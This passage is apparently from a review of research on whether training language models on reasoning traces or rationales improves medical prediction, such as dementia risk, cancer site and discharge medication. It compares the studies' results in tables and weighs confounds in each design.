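| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Models trained on correct traces beat those trained on incorrect traces in four of the seven comparisons, but beat those trained on answers alone in only two. One of those two wins was by 0.3 points. The other was against a model that was right 3.4% of the time, which looks more like a problem with its output format than a lack of reasoning. Training on incorrect traces also did not really teach models to reason wrongly. On CoTemp QA, these models still quoted the right fact for 57% to 75% of the test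 questions.

The same team also varied how readable the traces were, and reported the results there and in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). They trained four models on CoTemp QA with long traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations of them, or the short correct traces. They showed 100 people five questions each, with one type of trace, and asked for ratings out of five.

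| Type of trace | "Helped me understand why" | Mental demand | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.31 | 4.65 | Highest in three of the four models |
| Summary of R1 | 4.53 | 2.87 | Mostly in between |
| Explanation of R1 | 4.29 | 2.92 | Mostly in between |
| Short correct trace | 4.86 | 2.31 | Lowest |

Across these four ways of training, readability is negatively correlated with accuracy. This does not mean that confusing prose helps a model, because the types of trace also differ in length and content. The R1 traces go through the listed jobs one by one, while the correct traces are only about 45 words long. Both papers appear to describe the same set of ratings, so they do not confirm each other.

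### Clinical experiments

Su and colleagues ran the closest clinical version of the experiment. They used health histories from UK Biobank, a large British research database, to predict who would develop dementia within five years. For each training patient, a language model was given the outcome and wrote a rationale. Su and colleagues then trained two open models to give either the answer alone or a rationale followed by the answer. They did 72 training runs, tested each with seven ways of generating text, and reported the results as 504 configurations.

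The average AUROC was 0.734 for models trained on answers only, 0.604 for those trained on free-form rationales and 0.592 for those trained on stepwise ones. The p-values, as low as $10^{-57}$, are far too small because they were calculated as if the seven tests of each model were separate evidence, and every test used the same 853 people. But the gap is large, and even the best model trained on rationales (0.698) did worse than the median model trained on answers only (0.755).

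Bad rationales do not seem to be why these models' predictions got worse. A clinical expert gave a sample of the rationales average marks between 7.0 and 8.7, apparently out of ten, for logic, medical correctness and fidelity to the record. The models therefore learned from reasoning that would have received a good trace score.

One possible explanation is that when a rationale ends by declaring dementia likely, the model gives nearly every such patient the same high probability, which lowers the AUROC by making patients harder to rank. This can't be the whole explanation, because the yes-or-no predictions got worse too. Based on the reported precision and error counts, the best answers-only model found 91 of the 189 future cases with 26 false alarms, while the best model trained on free-form rationales found 77 with 86 false alarms. The rationale-trained model often treated common problems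 such as high body weight or smoking as sufficient evidence of future dementia, although many people with these problems never develop it.

In a separate comparison, Su and colleagues also trained the models to give the answer first and the same rationale afterwards:

| What the model learned to write | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then answer | 0.738 | 0.676 |
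| Answer, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

A rationale cannot affect an answer that comes before it, so the harm came from answering after the rationale, not from learning to write one. Su and colleagues suggest this happened because whoever wrote the training rationales knew the outcome, while the model has to write its own without it. This is plausible, but DeepSeek R1 also had the outcomes when it wrote the traces for *OncoReason*, and F1 rose there. Training a model on rationales written without the outcome would test the explanation.

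A single comparison on cardiovascular disease showed a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.669 against 0.632. All of these results come from random splits of one population, so they do not rule out that rationales would help at another hospital.

Human experts' rationales can also be less useful than additional labelled reports. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify which of 69 sites a cancer had started in, using pathology reports from three American cancer registries. Specialists had highlighted the words that justified the diagnosis. Starting with 87,252 reports, Metzner and colleagues added either 96,679 of these highlights or the same number of new labelled reports.

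| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports and highlights | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

A highlight averages 14 words and a report about 590, so the extra reports contained far more text. The comparison can still help a hospital decide what to ask its specialists to do, though reading a new report may take longer than highlighting one already read. These highlights are not written reasoning, and the models produced no written reasoning either. The models also seem to have depended little on the highlighted words. The basic model was 88.1% accurate after training on reports with the highlights cut out, almost the same as with full reports.

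#### Evidence in favour

Liao and colleagues obtained more encouraging results by adding 300,000 reasoning traces to millions of ordinary training examples. The traces covered decisions such as which tests to order or which diagnosis to make. GPT-4o wrote the traces using a map of medically related items in the patient's record. The scores are F1 scores on new cases from the Boston hospital.

| Model size | Without reasoning data | With reasoning data, direct answering | With reasoning data, written reasoning |
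|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.506 | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.604 | 0.628 | 0.642 |

The benefit seems to have two parts. The models improved even when they answered directly, and improved again when they wrote their reasoning first. But the versions with reasoning data were also trained further with reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the difference.

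The Stanford results are harder to attribute to reasoning. After further training on 128 examples per task, the small model reached an average AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.600 for the general model it was built from. This is a large gain at a different hospital, but the general model had been trained on neither the reasoning traces nor the millions of ordinary medical examples. The version trained without reasoning data would have been the right comparison, but Liao and colleagues report its results only for Boston.

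*CARE* (2026) trained models to predict how psychotherapy clients rate their relationship with the therapist. Adding rationales written by experts to the training data reduced the mean squared error for the emotional bond from 0.92 to 0.70, and both model families tested improved. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on reasoning traces for two sets of exam questions and found an average gain of 4.8 points on a third set. The baseline was not trained on the traces, so the gain could come from the medical facts in them rather than from the reasoning.

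#### Imitating traces or learning from answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own reasoning traces and receives a reward when its answer is right. *MediRec* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with imitating traces for choosing discharge medication at one Chinese hospital. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.573 after training on answers only, 0.561 after imitating traces and 0.581 after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. A second model, GLM4, also did slightly worse after imitation alone than after training on answers only, and best when reinforcement learning was added. However, the reward included F1 itself, and the study did not test the same rewards on a model that hadn't first imitated traces.

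*Med-U1* reports that reinforcement learning beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 19 points on some of its unfamiliar exam tasks. *Med-R³* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning generalises better, and argues that models trained by imitation memorise patterns of problem-solving. Neither result shows that models trained with reinforcement learning reason more soundly. *Position* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning in the maze experiments raised accuracy even in models trained on swapped traces, although very few of the traces these models produced were valid.

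Rewarding good predictions can also improve accuracy and trace scores together, as training did in *OncoReason*. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), training on patients' outcomes improved a model's predictions, and a judge model rated the trained model's clinical reasoning above the original model's in 39 of 50 pairs.

### When structured reasoning could help

Structured reasoning is most likely to help when the answer follows from several facts by steps that someone can write down, as when working out a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function. This would fit the large gains that Zhu and colleagues found in mathematics. They also found that traces helped more on harder tasks. Once a sign error in the printed equation is corrected, their fitted line implies that traces stop helping when accuracy with answers only reaches about 84%. But a task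 can also be hard because the evidence is weak. The average record in the dementia study had fewer than 18 entries, and no reasoning from those entries can make the answer certain.

If only some questions need reasoning, a model might be able to choose when to use it. *To Reason or Not to* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with two small models on four sets of medical questions. Each model first decided whether a question needed written reasoning.

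| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, always reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, selective | Qwen2.5-7B, always reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA | 70.9% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| MedMCQA | 58.3% | 56.7% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| MedQA | 64.7% | 64.0% | 57.1% | 54.6% |
| PubMedQA | 74.8% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 72.8% |

Selective reasoning cut the time taken by 13% to 45%, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The one large gain in accuracy was on a set of only 244 questions. These results suggest that many exam questions don't need written reasoning, but they don't show that the models picked the right questions to reason about. To show that, Zhan and colleagues would have needed to compare their method with answering every question directly and with reasoning on a random selection of questions.

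A second condition is a capable enough model, but the evidence for it is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that reasoning prompts lowered stronger models' scores by a smaller percentage, though not by fewer points. On CoTemp QA, correct traces led to better results than incorrect ones for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but not for the two smaller models, so a larger model may be better able to use a trace's content. But in *EHR-R1*, the total gain from reasoning was 3.8 points for both the smallest and the largest model. In the dementia study, with answers only, the model designed for reasoning did better than the other model, but with rationales it did worse.

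Traces also need to be grounded in the patient's record. Wu and colleagues found that reasoning hurt performance less when the trace shared more concepts with the record, although easier cases could explain this. Medical experts judged that the traces in *EHR-R1* supported their conclusions better than traces GPT-4o wrote without the map of related items. Liao and colleagues didn't test a model trained on the traces written without the map, so we can't tell whether better grounding improved accuracy. The dementia rationales were well grounded but still hurt performance. For prediction, a rationale also has to pick out the facts that distinguish people who will develop the disease from those who won't.

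Finally, written reasoning can improve an answer only if the answer depends on it. In *EHR-R1*, the same trained models did better when they wrote their reasoning first, which is some evidence that their answers depended on it. *ReMedi* (2026) reports large gains in predicting outcomes such as death and readmission from a method that trains on rationales, but acknowledges that the rationale and the prediction do not always agree. Dependence can also make predictions worse, as it did in the dementia study, where the same models predicted better when they answered before writing the rationale. A hospital can check whether writing the reasoning first helps by testing a model both ways on its own recent patients before adopting it.
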